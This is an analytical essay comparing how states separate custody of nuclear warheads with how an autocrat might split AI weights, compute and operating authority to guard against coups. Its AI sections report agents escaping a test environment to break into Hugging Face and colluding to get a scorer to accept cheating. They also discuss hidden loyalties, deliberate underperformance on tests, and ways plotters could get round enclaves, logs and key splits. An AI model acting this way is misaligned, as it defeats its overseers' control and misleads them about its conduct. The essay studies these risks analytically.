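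Under a rule from the same year, if any one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, all the finished weapons in the Commission's custody passed automatically to the military, and the notice travelled through military channels. This would have alarmed any ruler who feared his generals. The government adopted the rule because a practice alert in June 1955 had revealed serious delays. In 1960 it took the power to trigger the transfer from individual commanders and gave it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services.

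By 1966 the Commission expected to keep only about 1,800 weapons, or 6% of the stockpile. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving those up too, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967. A government that relied on civilian custody to prevent a coup would not have ended it for such a small saving.

Separate custody also survived at air-defence sites run by the National Guard, for a purely legal reason. In January 1969, Guard soldiers operated more than half of the air-defence units in the continental United States. They belonged to the individual states and were not employees of the Defense Department, so they could not have custody of nuclear warheads. A federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

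### The French putsch and the gendarmes

France had more reason to worry after the Algiers putsch of April 1961. General Jean Thiry had to choose between the rebels and President de Gaulle over the nuclear device at the Reggan test site. Tertrais's account in Sokolski and Tertrais also describes how France had set up control of the site.

The test group reported to the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission in Paris and had its own communications link. The colonel who ran the base also reported to Paris on operations but took orders on territorial defence from the military command for the Sahara. On 23 April, people at Reggan learned that the general in charge of that command had joined the rebels. The general pressed Thiry not to test the device, and his headquarters ordered every unit in the region to obey the rebel leader.

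Civilian engineers at Reggan urged Thiry to go ahead. The colonel did not trust the armoured troops who had come for an exercise, so he kept them in the desert on the pretext of continuing it. The engineers sent out a heavily guarded, empty convoy as a decoy, while one of them drove the nuclear part of the device about 50 km to the test tower in his small Citroën. At 3 a.m. on 25 April the base cut its communications with Algiers, and three hours later Thiry detonated the device. It produced perhaps a tenth of the planned energy.

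The direct line to Paris probably helped, because it gave Thiry a lawful order to set against the rebels' requests. Keeping the parts separate mattered less. The nuclear part and the explosives had been stored separately at Reggan, but only 200 to 300 metres apart. The only dedicated guards seem to have been one company of soldiers and one platoon of gendarmes, France's military police.

In 1964 France created a special gendarmerie unit to guard its nuclear weapons and enforce the government's control over them. The unit answers to the defence minister, not to the air force and navy commanders whose forces would deliver the weapons. Gendarmes are soldiers too, so France was using one branch of the military to watch the others, whereas America had taken its weapons away from the military in 1947.

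This is the most plausible case of a democracy separating control because of a coup, since the new unit came only three years after the putsch. But French nuclear bombers first went on alert that same year, 1964, and their weapons would have needed guards whatever the army's politics. De Gaulle's other precautions were casual. In the early years, he trusted his commanders to recognise his voice when he gave the order.

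### India without a coup

Indian civilians also kept nuclear weapons from a military that had never attempted a coup, and they divided the weapons more thoroughly than the Soviet Union or China did. When two civilian agencies held different parts of each warhead, a plotter would have needed people in both agencies and in the armed forces to assemble and deliver a weapon.

Admiral Prakash's explanation is that civilians feared giving the military leverage, but they could have feared that without fearing a coup. For example, officers who controlled the bomb might have demanded a bigger say in policy towards Pakistan without threatening to remove anyone from office.

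Submarines make this arrangement harder to keep. India announced its first nuclear deterrence patrol in 2018. If the submarines carry nuclear weapons on patrol, the navy must have complete ones aboard.

### Other reasons to keep warheads apart

Separate custody has at least five possible explanations besides fear of a coup. One way to compare the explanations is to ask when each would lead a government to end the practice.

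| Explanation | Separation should end when |
|---|---|
| Safety | Engineers make warheads safe enough to keep on missiles |
| Scarce warheads | The stockpile grows |
| Early technology | Ordinary military crews can assemble and maintain the weapons |
| Civilian control | Civilians come to trust the military or find another way to control it |
| Signalling restraint | The government gives up a policy such as no first use |
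| Fear of a coup | The ruler comes to trust his officers or finds another protection |

**Safety** explains why warheads are stored away from missiles better than it explains the choice of custodian, because a warhead is no more likely to explode by accident if soldiers guard it. A Soviet general said that his country kept warheads apart until it had better safeguards. But America gave its military the most powerful bombs in 1959, three years before Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. China still stores most of its warheads separately, although it probably has such locks.

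**Scarcity** fits the American trend toward military custody, since the stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959. Yet in 1952 the Joint Chiefs wanted the military to hold nearly all the weapons while they were scarce, so that it could move them where it needed them. Scarcity also fits less well across countries. America began handing nuclear components to the military when it had roughly 440 weapons, while China has about 620 and still keeps nearly all of them apart.

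**Technology** explains well how separation began, but not why it lasted. Early American bombs had a removable nuclear core, so the Commission could keep the cores while the military held everything else. Later weapons had the core sealed inside, which made that division impossible. In the Soviet Union, too, the atomic industry kept the first bombs, which only specialised crews could assemble. But American soldiers were doing the routine maintenance by 1950, and the Commission still kept some custody for another seventeen years. Early technology also can't explain why Russia stores its modern short-range warheads separately.

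**Civilian control** is a better explanation for separate custody in democracies. Truman gave it as a reason, and by the time he began to transfer weapons to the military, it answered to a civilian defence secretary, a post Congress had created in 1947. Civilians therefore gave up less control by handing over the bombs than they would have a few years earlier. India also fits this explanation, but Pakistan does not, because its army holds the weapons and makes the final decisions about them.

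**Signalling** works only if foreigners can see the restraint, or at least believe in it. American presidents kept their decisions about where to send weapons extremely secret, so the Commission's custody was probably not meant to reassure foreigners. Signalling better explains separate custody in China and India, which have both promised not to use nuclear weapons first. This explanation will look weaker if China puts warheads on its new silo missiles in peacetime while maintaining that promise.

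If rulers adopt separate custody out of **fear of a coup**, they should tighten it after a scare. France may have done so. But the Soviet leaders who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and so knew how suddenly a leader could fall, let missile crews take custody of armed missiles later that decade. China gave its central store to the missile force in 1980, little more than a decade after Lin Biao's unauthorised alert. Russia changed warhead custody little for several years after the 1991 coup.

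The need to fire quickly predicts the end of separation better than any of these. By 1967 American warheads were mounted on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time to decide had fallen from hours to minutes. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) gives this as a main reason people finally accepted military custody. Silo missiles also led the Soviet Union to end separate custody, and they may yet do the same in China.

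Technology and civilian control are the best-supported explanations for why governments first separated their weapons. Fear of a coup was at best one motive among several, and readiness does not explain the decision.

### Too few coups to count

There are too few cases to study warhead custody the way De Bruin studied coups, by comparing thousands of country-years. Nine states are known to have built nuclear weapons and kept control of them for some time. Tertrais lists only four coups or attempted coups in such states after they had a nuclear device: France in 1961, the Soviet Union in 1991, Russia in 1993 and Pakistan in 1999.

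This falls far short of what a statistical test would need. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. Suppose separate custody cut the success rate from 50% to 25%, which would be a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 55 attempts in states with separate custody and another 55 in states without it.

The four cases are not good tests of separate custody. The French device was not a deliverable weapon, Pakistan's army already controlled the arsenal, and the Soviet plotters are not known to have tried to remove warheads from storage. In October 1993, armed supporters of Russia's parliament attacked the General Staff building, which contained the nuclear command centre, but this is little evidence of how well the warhead depots would have withstood an attack.

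The explanations are also hard to separate because so many things changed together. In the United States, larger stockpiles, sealed weapons and faster delivery systems all arrived within about ten years.

Written records are of limited help. Censors removed many of the numbers and locations from the American custody history before releasing it, and most other nuclear states have published much less. A ruler who put his warheads in separate custody because he distrusted his generals would have good reason to tell them it was for safety. An officer who considered a coup but gave up because he could not get at the warheads is unlikely to have written that down.

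## Where powerful AI resembles a warhead and where it does not

A coup plotter with nuclear weapons still needs soldiers, but a capable enough AI system could do some of their work. An autocrat might therefore fear the people who run his country's best AI more than the people who guard its warheads. He would still have a strong reason to build it, because it could make him less dependent on his generals.

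### AI in place of accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, carry out a coup. The report is about systems that outperform the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. It gives three reasons why such systems would raise the risk:

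- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys one person. Today even a dictator needs many people to fight and govern for him, and some of them may refuse.
- Developers could build AI with hidden loyalties, which would pass its security tests and later take orders from whoever had arranged this.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and so out-plan or out-hack everyone else.

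In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the head of an American government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has these systems build hidden loyalties into their successors, which the armed forces install in drones and tanks. His combat robots eventually surround the White House. Saddam Hussein took a slightly similar risk when he trusted Husayn Kamil with both the weapons industry and his own security.

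Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters. An autocrat is already the head of state, so he has to worry about military officials and project leaders. The danger Forethought's report describes applies to autocracies too, but its remedies, such as legislative oversight, are mostly for democracies.

Most of the military routes to a coup that Forethought describes require an army that already uses autonomous weapons widely. Plotters could then hack the weapons, exploit their hidden loyalties, or abuse a command structure that gives one man too much control. A ruler who keeps human soldiers avoids much of this danger, but those soldiers could still turn on him. Automating only part of the army might not be safe either, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

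### Whether rulers can do without people

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI makes autocrats as secure as people often assume. One of their arguments is that real opponents are rare, so even an accurate surveillance system mostly flags innocent people.

To apply this to coups, suppose that ten of an army's 50,000 officers are plotting, and that a system classifies both plotters and loyal officers correctly 99% of the time. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 500 loyal officers, so only about one suspect in fifty would be guilty. Arresting all the suspects could create the kind of grievance that starts a coup. But investigators could look into about 510 officers one by one, so the argument is weaker for an officer corps than for a whole population.

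Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that officials in a dictatorship distort the data to look competent or vigilant. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, thinks the technology helps rulers more. It can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish officials they consider disloyal.

A Chinese system called Zero Trust gives some support to both views. It compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026). Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

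A ruler who finds his opponents still needs people to act against them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's AI street cameras did not prevent the huge protests of January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition and foreign militias.

These articles only partly address Forethought's concern about AI that replaces people, because they are mostly about AI that watches them. Gunitsky's argument, developed with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, comes closer. He writes that a ruler who automates his government will still need engineers to maintain and retrain the systems, and will be unable to judge their work. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later auctioned off the empire. During a mutiny like Wagner's, they could make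 a deal with the challenger and delay warnings to the ruler by a few hours.

The disagreement depends largely on how long AI will need human engineers. Gunitsky expects that need to last for the foreseeable future, though he says a prominent researcher told him AI would soon be fully autonomous. Forethought expects AI to take over AI research, which could leave a few senior leaders in control. A ruler would then have fewer engineers to fear but would depend even more on whoever trained the last systems that people could still check.

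### What happens to the argument for custody

Separate custody is supposed to leave a plotter with only part of a weapon, so he must recruit someone who may report him. AI differs from a warhead in ways that weaken some parts of this argument but not others.

| Warhead | AI model | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A single object | A file that people can copy without loss | Breaks the assumption that only the custodian has it |
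| Can frighten people while in storage | Does nothing until someone runs it | Supports the claim that one part is not enough |
| Has no everyday use | Is worth most when many officials use it | Breaks the claim that one body alone can do little |
| Changes little in storage | Needs frequent updates | Gives custodians more power, but makes stolen copies go out of date |
| Cannot help with a plot | Can advise or act for whoever runs it | Weakens the need to recruit people |
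| Inert | May act without orders | Adds a danger that the argument leaves out |

### Copies and imitations

A thief can copy a model's weights, like a nuclear code, without removing the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a fast network connection (10 gigabits per second) could transfer it in less than half an hour. A ruler can make a stolen code useless by changing it, but he has no similar way to disable a stolen model.

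The autocrat therefore has to prevent anyone from copying the model for as long as it matters. Suppose 50 people can copy it, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one copy gets out is about 40% in the first year and 92% within five years. Requiring two people to approve any access would lower these figures considerably, as it does for warheads, but a single leak would still be permanent.

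A rival can also make a rough copy of a model without obtaining its file. In distillation, developers train a weaker model on a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that America's adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the reasoning of the publicly released models on which those systems are built.

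In early 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so its accusation does not establish how much DeepSeek gained.

An agency with permission to use the ruler's AI could collect its answers and train its own model on them, even if a rival agency guarded the weights perfectly. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent risk, since a missile crew does not learn to build a warhead by handling one. The agency would need chips for the training, and somebody might notice the unusual number of questions. The copy would usually be worse than the original, though a plotter might not need the best model in the country.

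### Running, using and updating a model

Model weights on a disk are less useful to a coup plotter than a warhead in a bunker. The nuclear device at Reggan would have been useful to the French rebels of 1961 as a threat even if they could not detonate it, but nobody would be very frightened of model weights that their holder could not run.

The number of chips matters too. Forethought thinks AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of human-level systems by 2030, if the systems are as efficient as the human brain. A plotter with a stolen model and a few servers might have the equivalent of a brilliant adviser or a small staff, but not a workforce of that size. So the claim that a usable weapon needs more than one part holds up fairly well.

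The need for everyday use is a bigger problem for custody. A ruler can leave warheads locked up for decades and lose only some readiness, but AI gives him little unless people use it. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) lists scale, speed and efficiency as its advantages for authoritarian leaders, though it adds that activists can also use AI to organise. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

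A government that works this way has to give many officials some operating authority over the AI, and they can misuse that authority without having to seize the system. China's health-code system, which controlled who could travel during the pandemic, was much simpler than the AI Forethought describes. In 2022 officials in Henan province, whose job included running the system, reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

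A model also needs updating more often than a warhead needs servicing. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that people under surveillance change their slang, routes and habits, so last month's data becomes less reliable and the government has to keep retraining its systems. A custodian who retrains a model can change what it does, which gives him more power than a bunker guard has.

Forethought says that AI developers can already train systems to deceive users, but that in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. It warns that more advanced systems could hide their loyalties much better, or deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate them. Robert McNamara was mistaken for decades about whether American missiles had working locks, and a ruler could find a model's loyalties much harder to check than a lock.

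Constant updating does help the ruler in one way, because a stolen copy soon falls behind. Forethought expects that once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous gap in ability. A ruler with this year's model might then badly outmatch a plotter with last year's. Updates therefore partly offset the risk that copying poses to custody, provided the ruler can trust the people who supply them.

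### When the system itself acts

A capable AI could help a plotter choose whom to recruit, or do the recruits' work itself so that he has to approach fewer people. It might also refuse to help him, or report him, if its developers trained it to. A ruler would want that, but he would have to trust that the developers had not made exceptions for themselves.

AI can also do damage when nobody is plotting. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents acted outside their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that they were its own, according to Fortune (2026).

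METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned channel (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents had also worked together for several days to get the scoring system to accept cheating.

This shows a gap in the argument for custody, which assumes that a weapon stays where it is unless a person moves it. An AI system could escape even if all its human custodians were loyal to the ruler. The incident was not a bid for power, however, and it is weak evidence that AI would attempt a coup on its own.

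The incident also suggests a risk in using AI agents to guard one another. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may well act the same way. In the earlier example of two custodians, this means a high *r*, so extra custodians add little protection. A plotter might also present deliberate misuse as an accident of this kind, which would be hard to do with a convoy of warheads.

### Data centers as depots

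Large data centers are the part of powerful AI that most resembles a warhead. Forethought cites an estimate that they could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a rich state would have only a few of the largest. They are hard to hide because they stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. A ruler could surround one with fences and a separate guard force, as the Soviet Union did with its warhead depots, and the guards could stop everything running inside by cutting the power.

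The guards could do less to stop misuse by people who are allowed to use the computers. A warhead has to leave its depot on a truck, past the gate, but AI can be used over a network by people who may be in another city. A soldier at the gate cannot tell whether they are using it to forecast harvests or plan a coup. Chips kept in a few large buildings are also easy for a foreign enemy to bomb, so a government that wanted its AI to keep working in a war would have a reason to spread them out, which would make them harder to guard.

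Gunitsky writes that most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI systems and will have to rent them from abroad. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate a giant new data center in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky compares such operators to the foreign guards whom Byzantine emperors hired for their lack of a local following. Like a warhead custodian outside the army, a foreign company could refuse to serve a rebellious general, but it could also cut off the ruler. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of Anthropic, another American AI company. Anthropic shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

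## Dividing weights, compute and operating authority among rival agencies

An autocrat who builds his own AI need not fear that a foreign operator will cut him off, but he has to fear the officials who run it for him. He could give each part of the system to a different agency, as some rulers have done with warheads and missiles. Suppose his state works like this:

- The security service stores the model weights in encrypted form.
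- A ministry runs the data centers.
- The army and other government users submit tasks.
- The ruler's office approves uses and reads the logs.

A state laboratory trains new versions of the model. The ruler has split the decryption key between the security service and his own office, and decrypting the weights takes both shares. In theory, nobody below him has a usable system, because the security service cannot decrypt its copy of the weights alone and the ministry has only the chips.

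Much of the technology for this division exists because companies have a similar problem. The owner of a valuable model wants to prevent customers from copying it, while customers want to keep the owner from reading their data. NVIDIA, the American chip designer, publishes a design in which the model's owner keeps exclusive control of the weights even on a customer's own machines. The customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what is logged. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA added a version for developers who run leading models on other companies' servers.

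### An ordinary request

An army supply officer wants a plan for delivering fuel to twelve garrisons. Before he can get an answer, the model has to be running:

1. The ministry's machine starts a program inside an enclave, a protected part of the hardware whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read.
2. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program, so that outsiders can check that nobody has changed it.
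3. The security service and the ruler's office check the statement and send their shares of the key, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The program combines the shares, decrypts the weights and loads the model.
5. The officer's request arrives with a permit signed by the ruler's office. The program checks the permit, logs the request and returns the plan.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes steps 1 to 4 with a single key service. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a key split among several servers, each of which gives its share only to an enclave that has passed such a check. That key protects users' requests, but the ruler could protect the weights the same way.

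Step 4 is the weak point. The chips have to use unencrypted weights, because computing on encrypted numbers is still too slow for large models. So the weights are readable inside the ministry's building while the model is running.

The enclave is supposed to keep the ministry's engineers out, but they have physical access to the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that enclaves need better tamper-proofing to resist people with unsupervised physical access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable state hackers by 2028 or 2029. It points out that chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks, and that current enclaves cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

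The draft standard proposes two useful restrictions. Two authorised people must always be present near the machines, and the connection must have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At 10 megabits per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take more than 18 days, but the same connection could still carry well over 100,000 words of answers a second.

The security service loses most of its power after step 4, because it has already handed over its share of the key. A running model is like a missile with its warhead mounted. The ruler could restore some of this protection by making the enclave erase the key every 24 hours and request it again. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a related idea, in which a chip stops working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically authorises it. With daily renewal, plotters who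 seized a running model could use it for up to a day, while the Soviet plotters of 1991 held power for three days.

Whoever builds the program that runs inside the enclave could add code that leaks the weights or skips the permit check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that every party read the source code, build the program separately and confirm that the results match. This works only if the security service, the ministry and the ruler's office each have programmers good enough to notice a problem.

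| Agency | Could refuse by | Could copy | Could alter | Could misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security service | Withholding its key share at the next start | The encrypted file only | The stored file, though checks should detect it | Little, without chips |
| Ministry | Switching off the machines | The weights, by attacking the chips | The program, if nobody else checks it | Its chips, by running another model |
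| Army | Not applicable | The model's answers, to train an imitation | Nothing directly | Its permits, by disguising a task |
| Ruler's office | Withholding permits or its key share | Nothing, without the file | The logs, if it has the only copy | Its power to approve its own requests |

### Permits and logs

Encryption slows models only a little. NVIDIA reports that they run at up to 98% of their usual speed with it switched on. Human approval takes much longer. If 50,000 officials each send 20 requests a day, and a clerk in the ruler's office spends one minute on each request, the office needs about 2,100 clerks working eight-hour shifts.

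The agency with operating authority would have to approve kinds of use, such as "army logistics", instead of individual requests. Warheads are issued so rarely that a depot can wait for a written order each time, but officials would use an AI tool all day, and it would be nearly useless if every answer had to wait for a signature. The broader the permits, the more the ruler has to rely on logs, which reveal misuse only after it has happened.

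A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change old records secretly. Each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. If the security service keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint each evening, neither the ministry nor a clerk in the ruler's office can rewrite that day's entries unnoticed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the decryption key.

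But even a perfect log is useful only if the people who read it can recognise misuse. Forethought warns that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions, and that defensive and offensive work can look alike. For example, a list of fuel stocks near the capital could help the army prepare for a flood or a coup.

### A new version of the model

Six months later the laboratory finishes a better model. While training it, the laboratory had the weights in readable form, so it was better placed to copy them than any other agency. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that enclaves could in principle be used for training too, but that running a finished model in one is easier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's simpler alternative is to harden the training machines and destroy the unencrypted weights afterwards. The ruler would then have to trust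 that the laboratory had destroyed every copy.

The laboratory may also have shaped the model's loyalties. Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends and storing it in several safe places. Any agency could then use the fingerprint to detect later tampering, but not to find out what the laboratory taught the model.

Checking for hidden loyalties takes much deeper access. In an experiment that Forethought describes, auditors with access to the training data found an objective that researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only question the model missed it. The ruler would need auditors who could examine the data, the code and the model's internals. Those auditors could learn enough to build a rival model, or could join the laboratory's plot.

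An autocrat could also divide the work of training a model. Forethought proposes that one team write the rules for the model's behaviour, another turn those rules into training data and a third carry out the training. A plotter confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a hidden loyalty. The director of the laboratory might still command all the teams, much as the head of China's Rocket Force commands both the warhead store and the missile brigades.

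Once the auditors approve the new model, it goes to the security service for storage. The service can refuse to accept it, the ministry can fail to install it, and the ruler's office can withhold its key share. Any of them could block the new model for selfish reasons. For example, the security service might hold back a model that was better at finding corruption among its own officers.

Engineers have proposed hardware that would make joint approval harder to evade. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a second processor monitors each AI chip and enforces rules that nobody can change unless enough named parties agree. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts both processor and chip inside an enclosure that would erase their secret keys if somebody tampered with it. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip.

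With such hardware, the ministry's chips could reject any model that the other agencies had not approved. The hardware is still only a proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the system built in would displace ordinary ones in leading AI work roughly four to eight years after a manufacturer started work on them. An autocrat who imports his chips would need the manufacturer's help or a way to add the hardware himself.

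A different proposal is to lock the model itself. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) observes that enclaves protect only the place where a model runs, and develops a method that makes a model work properly only with a key. A stolen copy would then be much less useful. The method is at the research stage, and the laboratory would probably know how to undo its own lock.

| Tool | Status in late 2026 | Main limit for the ruler |
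|---|---|---|
| Split keys | Available | Protect little once the model is running |
| Enclaves | On sale | Weakest against whoever has the chips |
| Joint approval | Established practice | Fails if the officials collude |
| Tamper-evident logs | Available | Record misuse without stopping it |
| Chips that enforce jointly approved rules | Proposed | Need years of work and a willing manufacturer |
| Models that need a key to work | Research | The laboratory may know how to remove the lock |

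### An attempted coup

Suppose the chief of the general staff decides to remove the ruler while the ruler is abroad. He wants the model to work out which officers might join him and how few units he would need. He already has an account and a permit for military planning, so he can start by disguising his questions as an exercise. The laboratory may have trained the model to refuse or report such requests. If it did not, he has to worry only about whoever reads the logs.

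To get unrestricted help, he recruits the minister who runs the data centers. The minister cannot simply switch off the permit check, because it runs inside the enclave and not in the ministry's own software. His engineers can attack the chips, but that might take longer than the plotters have.

The ministry could more easily use one of the many capable models whose developers have published the weights, because it can load these onto its chips without a key from anybody. Such a model would probably be worse than the ruler's, but perhaps good enough. Until chips can reject unapproved models, the ministry's control of compute gives it more power than it was meant to have.

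Plotters would gain less from recruiting the security service alone. It can supply the encrypted file and half the key, but the file can't be decrypted without the other half. If the service and the ministry both join, they still need the ruler's office to start the model on new machines. They can keep using the copies already running, within the limits of the permits, until the permits are next due for renewal.

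The most dangerous person plotters could recruit is an aide who controls the key share in the ruler's office, because he can approve the general's requests and is the first to see the logs. Boris Yeltsin's chief of security took away the president's nuclear briefcase in 1995, and taking the AI equivalent could be as simple as picking up a device from a desk. The ruler could carry the device himself, but then the model would stop at the next renewal if plotters cut him off, as they did Gorbachev at Foros.

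The ruler could instead require two officials in his office to approve each sensitive use, and send a copy of the logs to the security service. That would restrain the aide, but it would also let the security service read the ruler's questions, and he may not want it to see any about replacing its director.

Dividing control of an AI among agencies, like dividing control of warheads, doesn't help much if the agencies conspire, as the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB did in 1991. Soldiers could also arrest the officials who hold the key shares and force them to cooperate.

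Giving several agencies a veto over the AI to stop misuse also gives each of them a way to disable the ruler's defences. He does not face this danger with warheads, because he is unlikely to need a nuclear weapon to defeat a coup in his own capital. But he might need AI to track the plotters, coordinate loyal units or operate their drones. The minister can cut the power, and the security service can withhold its share at the next renewal.

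### When each agency wants its own model

Agencies may not accept this arrangement for long. Another ministry's machines process the army's questions, and the ruler's logs record them, so army officers have good reason to want a private system. They could start with a published model and train it further on military data. The security service might do the same so that a rival ministry could not switch off its AI.

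The ruler can try to stop them by controlling the supply of chips, which are easier to count than copies of a file. That is hard if the army needs chips for its own drones and radars. Controlling the supply also makes the ministry that hands out the chips even more powerful.

An autocrat might even want a second model from an independent laboratory. Forethought advises governments to build military AI with systems from several independent projects, so that one project's hidden loyalties do not spread to every system. It also argues that if a single project is far ahead, no outsider will know enough to audit it. Forethought is advising democracies, but an autocrat who relies on one laboratory has the same problems.

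Two independent models could check each other's work. But if the army and the security service each have a model, the chips to run it and the right to decide how to use it, each has a complete system. The ruler then relies on rivalry between armed agencies instead of on division within one system. Whether he should prefer two complete systems or one divided system depends partly on whether he fears the laboratory that develops the models more than he fears his generals.

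### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a government may react when somebody else keeps influence over its AI. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history from a court opinion. Anthropic supplied its model, Claude, to the Pentagon under contracts that prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

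An appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says such a designation is meant for suppliers that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. A company that can still change its model after selling it could, in principle, sabotage it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on broader grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when the supplier of a vital AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

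It is less clear that fear of sabotage was the Pentagon's real motive. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. If the Pentagon had expected sabotage, it would probably have wanted to stop using Claude sooner.

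On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

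An autocrat would have the same complaint as the Pentagon, because he wants his laboratory and key holders to be able to refuse a rebellious general, but the same powers let them refuse him. Anthropic could take the government to court, whereas an official in a dictatorship who refused the ruler might go to prison. Officials who know this may obey anyone who seems to speak for the ruler, including an aide who has stolen the ruler's device.

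### Who holds the models in autocracies now?

In China, companies hold most of the best-known models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba trains its own models and runs them in its own data centers. The Communist Party has great power over such companies, but that is different from giving the weights to one state agency and the chips to another. Both companies have published the weights of many of their models, so no one can control who holds those weights.

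Chips are easier for Beijing to control because they are scarce. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, reports that it has also been closing smuggling routes. A Chinese ruler who wanted to divide control using imported chips would also have to trust an American manufacturer's word about what was running in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues mention a 2024 research design for enclaves on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so he might eventually have an alternative.

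Russia's main AI developers include Yandex, a technology company, and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. Each has its own models and computing facilities. This keeps AI out of the army's exclusive control, but each company still holds both the weights and the compute.

The Gulf monarchies rely more on relatives and foreigners. As of 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chaired Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, G42. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired the state-owned AI company Humain himself. These arrangements resemble the loyal-force design that Saddam Hussein used when he put his son Qusay in charge of his security. American companies also share control, since OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the giant data center in Abu Dhabi. That division comes from American technology and export policy, and there is no sign that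 Abu Dhabi's rulers chose it as protection against a coup.

None of these arrangements, as publicly described, divides weights, compute and operating authority among rival state agencies. This is weak evidence about what autocracies do in secret. The technical research comes mostly from Western companies and researchers who had other purposes, and a ruler who had divided control of a military model would have little reason to announce it.
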